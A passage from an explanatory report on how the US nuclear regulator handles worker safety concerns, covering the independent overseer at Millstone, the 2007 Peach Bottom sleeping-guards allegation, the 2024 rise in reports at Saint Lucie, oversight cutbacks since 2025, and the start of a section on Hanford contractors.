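The company promised to keep hiring Little Harbor for periodic reviews, which meant dropping the 12-month ban on further work. NRC staff did not object because they thought Little Harbor had proved its independence. Its past reports supported that view, but once Little Harbor could expect more business from the company, it lost one of the protections that had made those reports credible.

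The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that the commissioners voted to lift the order in March 1999. Four of the five accepted the company's promise of outside audits and asked staff to keep inspecting the work environment. Chairman Shirley Jackson, who dissented in part, wanted a revised order or licence amendment to make the audits binding until the reorganization was complete and the NRC had decided whether Unit 2 could restart. Her position was consistent with the staff's reasoning, which relied partly on future audits to justify ending the oversight.

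Little Harbor had overseen the company's handling of retaliation against Millstone's workers, but not the NRC's, which was also still under scrutiny. Three days after the vote, an independent team completed the NRC's *Report of Review Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999), which re-examined three discrimination cases at the plant and drew lessons from them.

### The proposal to make such remedies standard

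The NRC was already considering how to prevent situations like Millstone's before Galatis filed his petition. In 1993, after questions about how well it protected workers from retaliation, it appointed a team to review its program. NUREG-1499, the team's January 1994 report, argued that the perception of retaliation might affect a workplace more than whether retaliation had occurred.

The team therefore recommended a "holding period." If a worker complained that the company had punished her for reporting a concern, the company would continue her pay and benefits while it investigated. It could return her to her old job, give her another, or put her on paid leave. Colleagues would then see that a worker could report a problem and contest a dismissal without immediately losing her income.

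*Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns*, the NRC's May 1996 policy statement, endorsed the holding period as a voluntary measure. The NRC expected every licensee to maintain a safety conscious work environment, but let companies choose among employee concerns programs, ombudsmen, open-door policies and other methods. Some commenters had thought the statement would be unnecessary if the NRC used its existing powers to punish retaliation.

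The findings at Millstone suggested that a statement of expectations was not enough. In February 1997, four months after the Millstone order, the NRC asked for comments on making a safety conscious work environment a formal requirement. Officials would look for warning signs, such as findings of retaliation, or a rise in allegations to the agency while few workers used the company's own program. If they concluded that a company had failed, they could order one or more standard remedies:

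- a formal employee concerns program, if the company had none;
- an independent survey of the workforce, with follow-up surveys;
- an independent oversight group like the one at Millstone;
- a holding period policy.

Under the proposed policy, the holding period would last until two weeks after the company's final decision. If the worker complained to the Labor Department within those two weeks, she would continue to be paid until the department made a finding in its initial investigation, and she would not have to repay the money if she lost. Under such a policy, Vera English could have kept her income during the department's investigation if she had complained in time. The NRC also asked whether it should require holding periods and regular surveys at every licensee, not only those in trouble.

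The agency received 31 comments, most of them from the industry. *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments* (Callan, 1997) summarized them for the commissioners. The Nuclear Energy Institute called the plan an "unjustified radical departure from existing policy". It argued that officials' judgments would be subjective, and that a mistaken one could damage morale and undermine a company's own efforts. It also thought the NRC had no authority to require a holding period, and that such a period might encourage baseless complaints and discourage early settlements.

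The Union of Concerned Scientists also opposed the plan, although it usually wanted stricter regulation. It believed that the 1996 policy statement and rigorous, consistent enforcement of existing rules would be sufficient. It suggested that the NRC publicize its penalties against individual managers in the notices that companies use for training, because companies do not train staff on press releases. A local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers supported the proposal, saying that current regulations were inadequate.

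Callan, the NRC's Executive Director for Operations and most senior staff official, recommended withdrawing the plan. He thought the agency needed flexibility to deal with each company separately, and that it already had the power to issue orders like the one at Millstone. Staff would still watch for the warning signs, and companies could still use a holding period voluntarily. The commissioners never adopted the rule. According to the NRC, they directed staff in March 2003 to develop guidance, which became the voluntary advice of 2005.

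Under the decision, the NRC could still use the Millstone remedy at its discretion. A standard rule might have prompted the agency to act earlier at Watts Bar, where several of the proposed warning signs were present before 2016. But officials would still have had to decide that the signs amounted to a failure.

### Why the company complied

The reactors produced no electricity to sell while they were shut. The shutdown and repairs cost at least $1 billion, according to a Time estimate quoted by Christianity Today. The company needed the commissioners' consent to restart the reactors, and the order made its treatment of workers one of the conditions for that consent. Delay had cost the company little when its own reviewers criticized it, but now it was extremely expensive.

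The contrast with the previous five years is the best evidence that this pressure mattered. The company received much the same criticism in 1991, 1995 and 1996, yet its concerns program still had only a few staff. But new managers also took over in late 1996, and the company was under national scrutiny after Time put Galatis on its cover. Nobody can separate the effect of lost revenue from the effects of the new managers and the scrutiny.

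The NRC's leverage also depended partly on the reactors already being shut down for technical faults, which meant the agency did not have to close a working plant over the company's treatment of employees. After Unit 3 restarted, the company had less to lose, and in 1999 the commissioners disagreed about how much to trust it without a binding requirement.

Many of the terms that made Little Harbor credible do not require a licence. A company, including a frontier developer that admits outside evaluators, could accept the same access rules, simultaneous reports, public meetings and ban on future work by contract. At Millstone, however, a red grade meant that the reactors would probably stay shut, while a company that had agreed to these terms voluntarily could ignore an unfavourable grade and keep operating.

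## Peach Bottom, 2007: a report about sleeping guards goes back to the operator

The NRC required an outside overseer at Millstone because it did not trust the company to judge its own treatment of workers, but it let the owner of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in York County, Pennsylvania, investigate a report about its own guards. In March 2007 a former security manager warned the agency that guards there were sleeping on duty. The NRC asked the owner, Exelon, to look into it and accepted Exelon's answer that it had found no evidence. Nineteen days after the NRC closed the case, a television reporter told the agency that he had a video of the guards.

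### The letter of March 2007

Exelon held the licence, but a contractor, Wackenhut, supplied the guards. The letter's author had managed security at the plant for Wackenhut, and the Washington Examiner's *Critics* identifies him as John Jasinski. He wrote on behalf of guards who were afraid to raise the matter themselves. His letter went to the resident inspectors and reached the NRC's Region I office on March 27.

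According to a summary by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, which later examined how the agency handled the case, he wrote that guards were exhausted from overtime and 12-hour shifts. He said they napped for 10 to 15 minutes or longer in the plant's fortified watchtowers and elsewhere, and that colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. He claimed that Exelon and the NRC already knew, but that night inspections and staff surveys had failed because the guards kept quiet. He therefore suggested that the NRC investigate covertly, for example by putting cameras in the towers and in the "ready room," where guards waited between duties. He asked the agency not to contact him and not to tell Exelon or Wackenhut that the letter existed.

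Region I's review board discussed the letter, which contained no names or dates, on March 29 and again on April 11. NRC investigators had looked into a similar claim about the towers in 2005 and not substantiated it. The author had also raised ten other concerns that year, none about fatigue, and the NRC had not substantiated any of them. An engineer who reviewed this history thought the letter was contradictory because its author claimed both that colleagues had seen guards asleep in the towers and that the sleeping guards stayed out of sight. The engineer later admitted to the inspector general that the author's record may have made him less sensitive to the new concerns.

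The board could have asked the author to explain, but it respected his wish not to be contacted. He later told the inspector general that, if asked, he would have named guards who could confirm the story. The board saw no immediate safety issue and decided to ask Exelon to investigate.

### Exelon's answer

In its letter of April 30, Region I asked Exelon to evaluate concerns that guards were sleeping in the towers and other areas, that they feared retaliation from Exelon's management, and that management knew about the sleeping but was not dealing with it properly. Region I did not mention that guards woke one another for radio checks, or the author's suggestion to watch the staging area. According to the NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), staff presumably held back details to protect the author and his sources.

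On the same day, four NRC inspectors began a week-long security inspection at Peach Bottom. They toured three of the towers, but nobody had told them to look for sleeping guards. Two of them knew about the allegation only because one had attended the first board meeting.

Exelon replied on May 30 that it could not substantiate any of the concerns. Two investigators from its corporate organization, who did not report to the plant's managers, had interviewed five managers and nine guards and checked records of working hours and complaints. They concentrated on the towers because the NRC's letter named them, and never visited the ready room. They interviewed nobody from the shift that later appeared in the video, because it was off duty at the time.

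Exelon also cited its precautions. Supervisors visited each post at least twice a shift, guards had to stand up and walk around about every 15 minutes, and the company made random radio checks. The NRC security inspector who reviewed the reply doubted that supervisors could surprise anyone in a tower. He thought random radio checks were the only practical way to catch a sleeping guard. But the author had warned that guards woke one another to answer the radio. The inspector called Exelon to ask how the checks worked and was satisfied with the answer.

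The NRC closed the allegation as unsubstantiated on August 22. Its board had met within two days of receiving the letter, and the case took less than five months, but nobody had followed up on the suggestion about the ready room.

### The video and its consequences

Kerry Beal, a Wackenhut guard, had meanwhile filmed his colleagues four times between March and August. Mufson (2008) reports in *Video of Sleeping Guards Shakes Nuclear Industry* that supervisors had told Beal to be a team player when he raised the problem, and that he alerted the NRC before he started filming. The NRC's account attributes the March warning to the former manager, and the first contact with Beal that it mentions was in September.

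On September 10 a reporter from WCBS, a New York television station, told the NRC about the video. He gave few details, and NRC staff had not yet seen the video. The review board still met twice that day, and the agency called Exelon. Resident inspectors began extra checks, some at night, and found nobody asleep. Exelon interviewed its guards again, and several named the colleague they believed had filmed them. When Exelon's investigators confronted him, he ended the interview and refused to answer questions without the NRC present.

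An NRC special inspection team visited the plant from September 21 to 28 and found that ten guards, all on the same shift, had been inattentive at least once. They were in the ready room, where guards could read, eat or relax as long as they were ready to respond to an attack. The door was locked and a file cabinet blocked the view from outside, so supervisors could not check on them unannounced. According to the NRC's presentation of the results, the team also found that supervisors had failed to correct inattentive behaviour, but that security had not fallen significantly. The video confirmed part of the March letter but could not show whether the claim about the towers was true.

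Exelon decided at the end of September to drop Wackenhut at Peach Bottom and employ its own guards. It later announced that it would do the same at all 10 of its nuclear plants, and Wackenhut's chief executive left in January without a public explanation, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2008) reported.

In January 2009 the NRC proposed fining Exelon $65,000 and issued a notice of violation to Wackenhut, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2008. Its investigators had concluded that guards were deliberately inattentive and that others deliberately failed to report them. In 2006 Exelon had turned down Wackenhut's request to spend $150,000, more than twice the proposed fine, on upgrades that might have made the ready room less conducive to sleep, according to *Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar*. Wackenhut lost its contract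 more than a year before the NRC proposed the fine. National television coverage probably influenced the decision to end the contract, though Exelon was also facing an intensive NRC inspection.

Beal also lost his job at the plant. Exelon did not hire him for its new guard force because he "did not meet the selection criteria," according to the Washington Examiner's *Peach Bottom whistle-blower fired* (2007). His lawyers asked the NRC to investigate Exelon's response to his reports and the retaliation he said had followed, according to an article on the website of the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA, 2007). Whatever Exelon's reasons, other guards could see that the man who had proved guards were sleeping no longer worked there.

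### What the reviews found wrong

The NRC's review team, overseen by Region I's own deputy administrator, reported in February 2008. It concluded that staff had followed the allegation procedure for two of the three concerns. The third concern was that managers knew about the sleeping, and the team found that staff should have examined Exelon's reply to it more thoroughly. Exelon had written that it dealt properly with past cases of inattention but gave no specifics, and the NRC did not ask for any. The team doubted that a more thorough effort would have exposed the problem before September.

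The inspector general was more critical. Under the procedure at the time, staff were not supposed to refer allegations against a licensee's management to the licensee, and two of the three concerns were about Exelon's managers. According to the review team, the board had reasoned that the letter accused managers of doing too little, rather than nothing, and did not contain enough detail for a wrongdoing investigation. That reasoning may explain why the NRC did not open an investigation, but it does not justify asking Exelon to assess its own managers.

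The inspector general also criticized Region I for treating similar warnings so differently. The reporter's claim to have a video was a reason to take the second warning more seriously. But staff could have sought better evidence in March by contacting the author or telling the security inspectors what to look for.

A panel of senior NRC executives then recommended changes, which the agency first issued as interim guidance. The NRC (2009) presented them at a public meeting, and the NRC incorporated the guidance into its 2010 directive on allegations. Several of the current rules for handling an allegation therefore go back to mistakes in this case:

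| What happened in 2007 | What the new guidance required |
|---|---|
| Staff did not contact the author because he had asked them not to | Staff contact every alleger they can reach, even one who has asked for no contact |
| Exelon received too little detail and looked in the wrong place | The company calls the NRC at the start to confirm what it should investigate |
| Exelon interviewed nobody from the shift in the video | The company explains how it chose whom to interview and provides its questions |
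| The NRC relied on Exelon's reply and a telephone call | Staff independently verify parts of the reply |
| Visiting inspectors had no instructions to follow up the letter | Managers tell inspectors about open allegations in the areas they will inspect |

Verifying replies and briefing inspectors are most useful when an agency can enter the plant. The NRC could already enter Peach Bottom. It had inspectors based at the site, and four more arrived on the day it wrote to Exelon, but it did not direct any of them to check the claim.

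### Whether to ask the company at all

After the public meeting in February 2009, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that had worked with the Peach Bottom whistleblowers, asked for a more basic change. The NRC's procedure then encouraged staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to licensees, and POGO wanted this changed to "as few allegations as possible." POGO accepted that the NRC should call the company about an immediate danger, and that the change would require more staff.

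POGO argued that workers go to the NRC because they want the regulator to act, often because they have already reported the problem to the company or are afraid of it. A company investigating its own management has a conflict of interest, and it cannot issue subpoenas or make witnesses testify under oath, as the NRC can. Many guards also thought the industry controlled the NRC, and POGO believed the agency could change their minds by investigating allegations itself. Doing so would also reduce the risk of revealing an alleger's identity to the company.

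The NRC defended its policy on the grounds that the licensee is responsible for safety and has access to the plant. It had historically asked licensees to evaluate about 40% of allegations. Investigating all of these itself would have taken substantial resources. Region I alone convened about 350 review boards in 2007. The security inspector who reviewed Exelon's reply told the inspector general that the agency lacked the resources to routinely verify such replies by inspection.

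The case supports POGO's argument about the conflict of interest. It also shows that protecting identities can weaken an investigation when the company conducts it. Region I withheld details that might have led Exelon to its source, and Exelon's investigators then missed the ready room. NRC inspectors could have worked from the full letter. The letter's author had also warned that earlier referrals led only to surveys in which guards said nothing. Region I still referred the report to Exelon, which relied partly on interviews.

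It is less clear that the NRC would have caught the guards by investigating on its own. Its investigators had not substantiated the 2005 claim about the towers. Its resident inspectors found nobody asleep in September, even with extra checks. When the special team interviewed guards from the shift in the video, the guards denied knowing about any inattentiveness. The NRC Office of the Inspector General noted in another report that the agency announced its security inspections in advance to reduce the burden on licensees, so inspectors might not see how a plant's security normally worked. The NRC had never used the covert methods the author proposed, which included undercover staff and observation from a nearby hillside. It feared that inspectors might startle armed guards.

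A badly run NRC investigation can also discourage witnesses. In a letter to Region I, POGO alleged that NRC investigators had interviewed Peach Bottom guards in the presence of lawyers for Exelon or Wackenhut. POGO thought guards would be less forthcoming because the lawyers represented companies that could punish them.

The best opportunity the NRC missed was probably to talk with the letter's author, who could have pointed investigators to witnesses no matter who carried out the inquiry. POGO also objected to the NRC's use of earlier cases to discredit new allegers. It wanted staff to use those cases to understand what a new allegation added, and not to assume it was groundless because they had failed to substantiate an older one. This approach would have helped at Peach Bottom, where the guards were allegedly working together to avoid being caught.

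Exelon was more useful once the evidence was public, because it could replace the contractor and change how the guards worked. It had already moved the ready room in July to a place with better lighting and temperature control. The NRC's argument about access and responsibility is therefore a better reason to have the operator fix a problem than to have it find out whether the problem exists. The argument also applies better to a faulty valve, which an NRC engineer can test after the company replies, than to a sleeping guard, who may be awake by the time anyone checks.

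The NRC did not adopt POGO's wording. Its 2010 directive limited requests to "selected allegations, if appropriate," but the 2024 version again favours them "whenever possible and appropriate." Under the current conditions, the NRC would generally not ask Exelon to judge whether its own senior managers had ignored the sleeping guards, though it might still send Exelon the claim about the towers.

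### When a report contains restricted information

A detailed report about a plant's guards could also help someone planning to attack the plant. Some of these details are Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but legally restricted because it concerns the physical protection of nuclear plants and material. The NRC's regulations limit access to people who need the information for their work, and generally require them to have passed a background check. They must lock it in a security container when it is unattended. Except in emergencies, they may send it electronically only over approved secure equipment. Classified information has stricter rules, and the people who handle it need a security clearance.

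These rules complicate an allegation from the first call. A guard should not describe a gap in the plant's defences over an ordinary telephone line or by email. NRC staff need to stop her before she gives the sensitive details, then arrange a meeting or a secure connection. A resident inspector can meet her near her workplace, but colleagues may notice. The NRC also has to keep the restricted pages apart from ordinary allegation files and find reviewers who are allowed to read them. The licensee's security managers may be responsible for the problem, but NRC staff may be tempted to ask the company because those managers usually know the details already.

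When the NRC closes a case, it must decide how much it can tell the alleger. The NRC's *Guidance for Correspondence with Allegers Involving Security-Related Concerns* sorts concerns by their potential seriousness. If a weakness might affect many plants, such as a defect in a brand of intrusion detector, the closure letter restates the concern but does not describe what staff did or concluded. A concern that would be more than a minor violation if true also gets a limited response. Workers who report serious weaknesses may therefore learn less about the outcome than those who report trivial ones.

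This secrecy can also make the NRC's work less reliable, because an alleger who reads a full explanation may notice a mistake. The person who wrote the Peach Bottom letter received no closure letter because he had asked not to be contacted. The review team thought he might have provided more information if he had known that the NRC could not substantiate his concerns. Even if he had wanted a closure letter, the restrictions on security matters might have kept the NRC from telling him which rooms Exelon had checked. He would then have had no way to point out that Exelon's investigators had missed the ready room. The problem may have been widespread, since security was the largest category of concerns the NRC received in 2008.

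The public gets even less information. In October 2007 TMIA asked the NRC why it had published its findings on Peach Bottom but not those on security lapses at Three Mile Island, another Exelon plant. The group also quoted a letter in which the NRC's senior allegation coordinator declined to say more because the issues were security-related. In 2009 the NRC acknowledged that it had released more than usual about Peach Bottom because the matter was already public. The public therefore learned more than usual about a case in which a guard's video had reached a television station, and this gives workers a reason to go to the press when official channels tell them little.

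An independent reviewer can provide some accountability without publishing a plant's security arrangements. The inspector general read the allegation file, interviewed the staff who handled it, and reported publicly on their mistakes. But this happened only after POGO complained and the video aired on national television. If Beal had not filmed his colleagues, the March letter would probably have stayed in a closed file as an unsubstantiated allegation.

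## Saint Lucie, 2024: what the number of reports tells the regulator

The NRC tracks how many reports come from each plant, because workers who trust their employer to fix a problem have less reason to go to the government. In 2024 it received 20 reports from workers at Saint Lucie, a two-reactor plant that Florida Power & Light (FPL) runs, up from four the year before. NRC inspectors found that senior managers' behaviour had left most of the plant's operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns up the chain of command.

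### How the NRC counts reports

The NRC's allegation procedure requires staff to analyze trends every year. For each site, they count the reports from "onsite sources," meaning current and former employees of the licensee or its contractors, and anonymous allegers, who the agency assumes work there. They exclude reports from members of the public and from managers who, on the company's behalf, notify the NRC of suspected wrongdoing. These reports would be little help in judging whether workers trust the company's internal channels.

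Large workforces generate more reports, so the NRC sets a higher threshold for closer review at bigger sites, according to its trends report for 2024. A site with one reactor exceeds the threshold if it has more than 2.25 times the median number of reports for operating sites. The multiple is 3 for two reactors and 4.5 for three. The median in 2024 was three reports, so a two-reactor site needed more than nine. Only Saint Lucie and Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois with 11 reports, qualified for closer review. TVA's Sequoyah plant, with eight, fell just short. This method requires many similar workplaces, so a median would mean little in an industry with only a handful of employers.

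A low count is hard to interpret. If workers at a plant make only one report in a year, the employee concerns program may be resolving problems well, or workers may be too frightened or discouraged to contact anyone. TVA faced the same uncertainty in the 1980s when concerns at its Bellefonte site dwindled to zero. High counts can also have an innocent explanation. At Millstone in 1997, NRC staff credited encouragement to speak up. The NRC therefore treats a rise as a reason to interview people at the plant and find out what caused it.

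### What inspectors found at Saint Lucie

Reports from Saint Lucie increased in each of the first three quarters of 2024. Three out of four came from FPL employees and most of the rest from contractors. The NRC put the anonymous share at 4%, although The Tributary, a Florida news outlet that investigated the plant with the Tampa Bay Times, described the reports as anonymous. The workers raised ten concerns about a chilling effect, six about retaliation and five about the corrective action program.

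By June 28 the NRC had completed an inspection that included the plant's environment for raising concerns. Inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, who felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, but most were hesitant to take a nuclear safety concern to the employee concerns program. An NRC specialist in safety culture also led interviews with about 75 people in the operations department, whose answers were much worse. Averaging survey results across departments could have hidden this difference.

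The Tributary reported that operators described several widely known incidents in which senior managers had reacted to safety concerns in ways that looked like retaliation. The operators believed top officials cared only about production. Some were afraid to file anonymous complaints online in case the system recorded their computers' addresses, so they passed concerns through a union representative. If several people speak through one representative, the number of reports will understate how many people are worried.

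The NRC substantiated the claim of a chilled work environment in operations, but none of the six retaliation concerns. One-third of the workers who raised retaliation concerns decided not to pursue them. These results are compatible, because inspectors can establish widespread fear more easily than one manager's motive. FPL's employee concerns program had also noticed more concerns from operations that year, but none were about retaliation, which workers were reporting to the NRC instead.

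Seven of the reports from 2024 led to some regulatory action, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*, although one action can cover several reports about the same matter. The NRC did not send FPL a formal letter about the chilled environment like the one it had sent TVA about Watts Bar in 2016. FPL's spokesperson told The Tributary that inspectors had cited no violations because the company was already correcting the problem, but a chilled environment is not a violation in itself.

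The agency's inspectors reviewed FPL's corrective actions in December 2024. They returned in March 2025, read two independent assessments of the plant's safety culture, and interviewed 29 people, most of them from operations. They found no new problems.

FPL also pointed out that the NRC had given the plant its highest performance rating, green. The NRC (2025) concluded that Saint Lucie had operated safely throughout 2024. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told reporters that the NRC discourages inspectors from escalating their findings and that this had caused "grade inflation." Inspectors had found two mechanical problems that management had left unaddressed for years, one of which led to an emergency shutdown.

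The cause of the breakdown in trust is less clear. Richard Polich, an expert witness for Florida's consumer advocate, testified that FPL had cut about a quarter of the jobs at its two nuclear plants, and suggested that staff were having to do more with less. FPL dismissed his testimony as conjecture and said the numbers were lower because it had moved staff to its corporate organization. FPL's managers already knew about earlier problems. An internal review that began by 2020 had concluded at one point that Saint Lucie had the worst operational focus in the American nuclear industry.

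The NRC's published site tables show that the increase in reports was brief. The figures below count only reports from onsite sources, and the 2025 figures come from the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*.

| Plant | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint Lucie | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Quad Cities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 4 |

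The fall to two reports at Saint Lucie is as ambiguous as any other low count. The interviews of March 2025 suggest that conditions had improved, but they covered far fewer people than the earlier interviews that revealed the problem. Gay Henson, a union official who had dealt with a chilled work environment at a TVA site, told The Tributary that rebuilding trust there took years and that workers who cannot raise concerns may go silent. In April 2026 the NRC renewed the licences of both Saint Lucie reactors, which can now run until 2056 and 2063, according to FPL (2026).

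### Why Quad Cities was different

Reports from workers at Quad Cities also rose sharply in 2024, and most again came from the licensee's own employees. They followed no strong pattern, though security came up more often than other subjects. Only one person alleged a chilled work environment, in an anonymous report that was too vague for the NRC to evaluate.

In late 2024 NRC inspectors held interviews and focus groups with 179 people from operations, engineering, radiation protection, maintenance and security. They concluded that the environment for raising concerns was adequate and that workers in the security department, the source of the most concerns, were comfortable speaking up. The plant had also dealt with the findings of an August 2023 NRC inspection of its work environment.

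The plant's own employee concerns program investigated more nuclear safety concerns in 2024 than in 2023, and both the program and the NRC noticed a trend in the health physics department, which handles radiation protection. Workers were apparently using the internal channel as well as the NRC, which makes it less likely that they had lost trust in the company. But the NRC could not have distinguished the two plants by the totals alone, because internal concerns from operations had risen at Saint Lucie too. It also needed to know what the reports were about and to have access to the workers.

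### National totals and the substantiation rate

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 across all the reactors, materials facilities and suppliers it oversees, down from 268 in 2023. The number of separate concerns fell faster, by 12%. Allegations had been declining since 2015 but began to rise again in 2021.

These totals are a poor measure of how many workers speak out. Licensees reported 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024, often after opening an internal investigation. Consumers also contact the NRC about radioactive products for sale online, such as gunsights.

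The NRC's site tables add up to about 160 reports from workers at operating reactors in 2024 and 134 in 2025. Saint Lucie and Quad Cities account for almost all of the drop. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which covers all outside sources, lists two reports from Saint Lucie and one from Quad Cities in the first half of 2026. Palisades, a plant in Michigan, had six in those months, after eight in all of 2025 and three in 2024.

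From 2020 to 2024 the NRC substantiated an average of about 22% of reactor concerns and 47% of materials concerns. The reactor rate peaked at 26% in 2023 and fell to 18% in 2024. The materials rate fell from 56% to 39%, though some of the 2024 concerns were still open when the NRC calculated it. One possible reason the materials rate is higher is that staff can confirm an improper online sale more easily than a manager's motive.

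A substantiation rate measures how often the NRC confirmed what people reported, not how often they were right. The NRC closed the 2007 letter about sleeping guards as unsubstantiated, but a video later confirmed part of it. A worker may describe a fault accurately and engineers may still decide that it breaks no rule and creates no danger, or the worker may withdraw before anyone reaches a conclusion. The rate also gives trivial and serious faults the same weight.

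The substantiation rate also depends on who comes forward and how thoroughly the NRC investigates. If fear silences everyone except workers with documents to prove their case, the rate may rise while the plant becomes less safe. The rate may fall if the NRC has fewer inspectors to check claims, even though the claims are just as good. A change in the rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the NRC has changed, and it has changed a great deal since May 2025.

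### Inspections and the allegation program since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to speed up licensing, revise its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight of reactors. The order built on the ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan 2024 law that also called for more efficient inspection.

The changes affect the type of inspection the NRC used at both Saint Lucie and Quad Cities. Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), a team spent about 250 hours at each plant every two years examining how the company found and fixed problems. One of the inspection's four subjects was whether workers felt free to raise concerns. NRC staff wanted to end these routine inspections and send a team only to plants that met certain criteria. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners kept the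 routine inspection but made it smaller. Two inspectors instead of four will now visit every three years and examine only the corrective action program.

*Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, puts the new inspection at 105 to 121 hours. Inspectors can still look at obstacles to the "free flow of information" at a plant, but only as an option in their yearly follow-up work. The NRC can also still send a special team when reports increase, so it could respond to another Saint Lucie. But it will be less likely to find a chilled environment at a plant where workers have stopped reporting, because there would be no increase in reports to prompt it to send that team.

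*Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2025) records the nuclear industry's recommendation that the NRC stop inspecting work environments altogether, on the grounds that there is no regulation to inspect against. But the inspectors at Saint Lucie identified a problem that FPL then had to address, even though they had no rule to cite.

At the same meeting, in September 2025, NRC officials proposed changes to the allegation program. Staff would send minor technical concerns straight to the licensee's corrective action program, with no formal NRC investigation or response. They would also give low priority to more kinds of concern, including those more than five years old. Industry representatives suggested that the NRC should not require a formal response on somewhat more serious issues either, if their safety significance was very low.

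The proposal would free staff to work on more important cases, and many minor faults belong in the corrective action program. But a worker may have gone to the NRC because the company ignored her entry in that program. If nobody reports back to the NRC, the agency also won't learn whether such concerns were valid, and its substantiation rate will be less informative than it is now.

The NRC's case for less inspection is based on the industry's record. King (2026) reported in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% over 25 years. Sudden reactor shutdowns since 2020 were about half as frequent as in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent increase. King, the agency's most senior staff official, argued that the NRC could concentrate on the greatest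 risks without weakening safety. The commissioners said that staff could restore inspections if performance declined significantly.

This is good evidence that plants have become more reliable, and a fair reason to inspect some equipment less often. It is weaker evidence that workers can speak freely, because Saint Lucie had green ratings while most of its operators were unwilling to use their chain of command. By the time poor communication leads to more shutdowns or accidents, the NRC will have missed the chance to catch it early.

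### Staff and independence

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, counted 443 departures from the NRC and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026. Losses were particularly heavy in the reactor and materials safety teams and among staff with at least ten years' experience. The agency had hired nearly 350 people in the last year of the Biden administration.

Some of the decline began before the executive order. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, noted that the NRC, once ranked the best medium-sized federal agency to work for, had dropped to 23rd of 26 by 2023. The number of more serious enforcement actions the NRC took barely changed, from 73 in 2024 to 71 in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis. Seven resident inspector offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, but the NRC described this as an improvement on earlier years.

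The dispute over the NRC's independence is about who controls its commissioners and rules. In June 2025 Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had spoken publicly about the importance of that independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Seth Cohen, a lawyer who is now the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told people at a meeting that summer to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do," according to records that ProPublica reviewed. The White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules before the agency can issue them.

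The White House replied that the president appoints all commissioners and can fire them, and that every agency must now submit its rules for review. Trump's team had defended Hanson's removal by saying that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction." Supporters of the changes argue that the NRC had become too slow and that rules written for large conventional reactors make little sense for small new designs. Brett Rampal, who works for an energy consultancy, told ProPublica that the agency had been "frozen in time."

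The critics include people who want more nuclear power. Scott Morris, who retired in 2025 as the NRC's second-ranking career operations official, voted for Trump twice and supports deregulation, but warned that political appointees could now significantly influence the agency's decisions. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supported faster licensing but urged the government not to damage public confidence in the NRC's independent oversight. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told ProPublica that the NRC was no longer an independent regulator.

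None of this proves that political pressure has changed the outcome of a worker's allegation. The more immediate risk is that workers will expect it to. A technician who believes that the NRC answers to people close to the industry has less reason to give it her name. If she stays silent, the NRC receives fewer reports, as it would if the plant were better run.

NRC employees may also be reluctant to speak up. One official told ProPublica that colleagues "think twice" before raising something the industry or the White House would dislike. The evidence comes from a few anonymous officials, and the agency's formal channels for disagreement still exist. At least one person used them to object to a proposal in the 2026 inspection changes to raise the threshold for recording minor findings. The NRC adopted the change and kept the objection and its reply confidential.

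## Hanford: reporting channels where there is no licence

At Hanford, in Washington State, government reactors made plutonium for nuclear weapons during the Second World War and the Cold War. The Department of Energy now pays contractors to clean up the site, including about 56 million gallons of waste in 177 underground tanks. The department owns Hanford, hires the companies that work there, writes most of the nuclear safety rules and enforces them. An engineer who tells the department that a design is unsafe is therefore telling the organization that wants the project finished and will probably have to pay for a redesign. The NRC was not in this position at Millstone, where a longer shutdown cost the plant's owner money but cost the NRC nothing.

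### How the department controls its contractors

The Department of Energy has no licence to suspend, so it relies mainly on its contracts. Its internal directives, called orders, bind a contractor once they are part of the contract. CustomsMobile's *Whistleblower protection for contractor employees* describes a standard clause that requires contractors to follow the department's whistleblower regulation, 10 CFR Part 708, and to put the same requirement into subcontracts at every level. The department kept the section that implements this regulation when it edited its procurement rules in May (Department of Energy, 2026).

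The department can refuse to reimburse some of a contractor's costs, reduce its fee or end the contract. These are serious threats to a company whose main customer at the site is the government. But replacing a contractor in the middle of a large project is slow and expensive for the department too, so a contractor may doubt that the department will end the contract.

The department also has its own nuclear safety regulations and can fine contractors that break them. The fines apply to contractors that the government indemnifies under a federal system of accident insurance, which means it covers their liability if a nuclear accident injures people. In the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), officials described this indemnification as critical to getting contractors to work for the department. The government can therefore attach safety rules to a financial protection that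 companies need, even where it does not license them.

### Two ways to raise a safety problem

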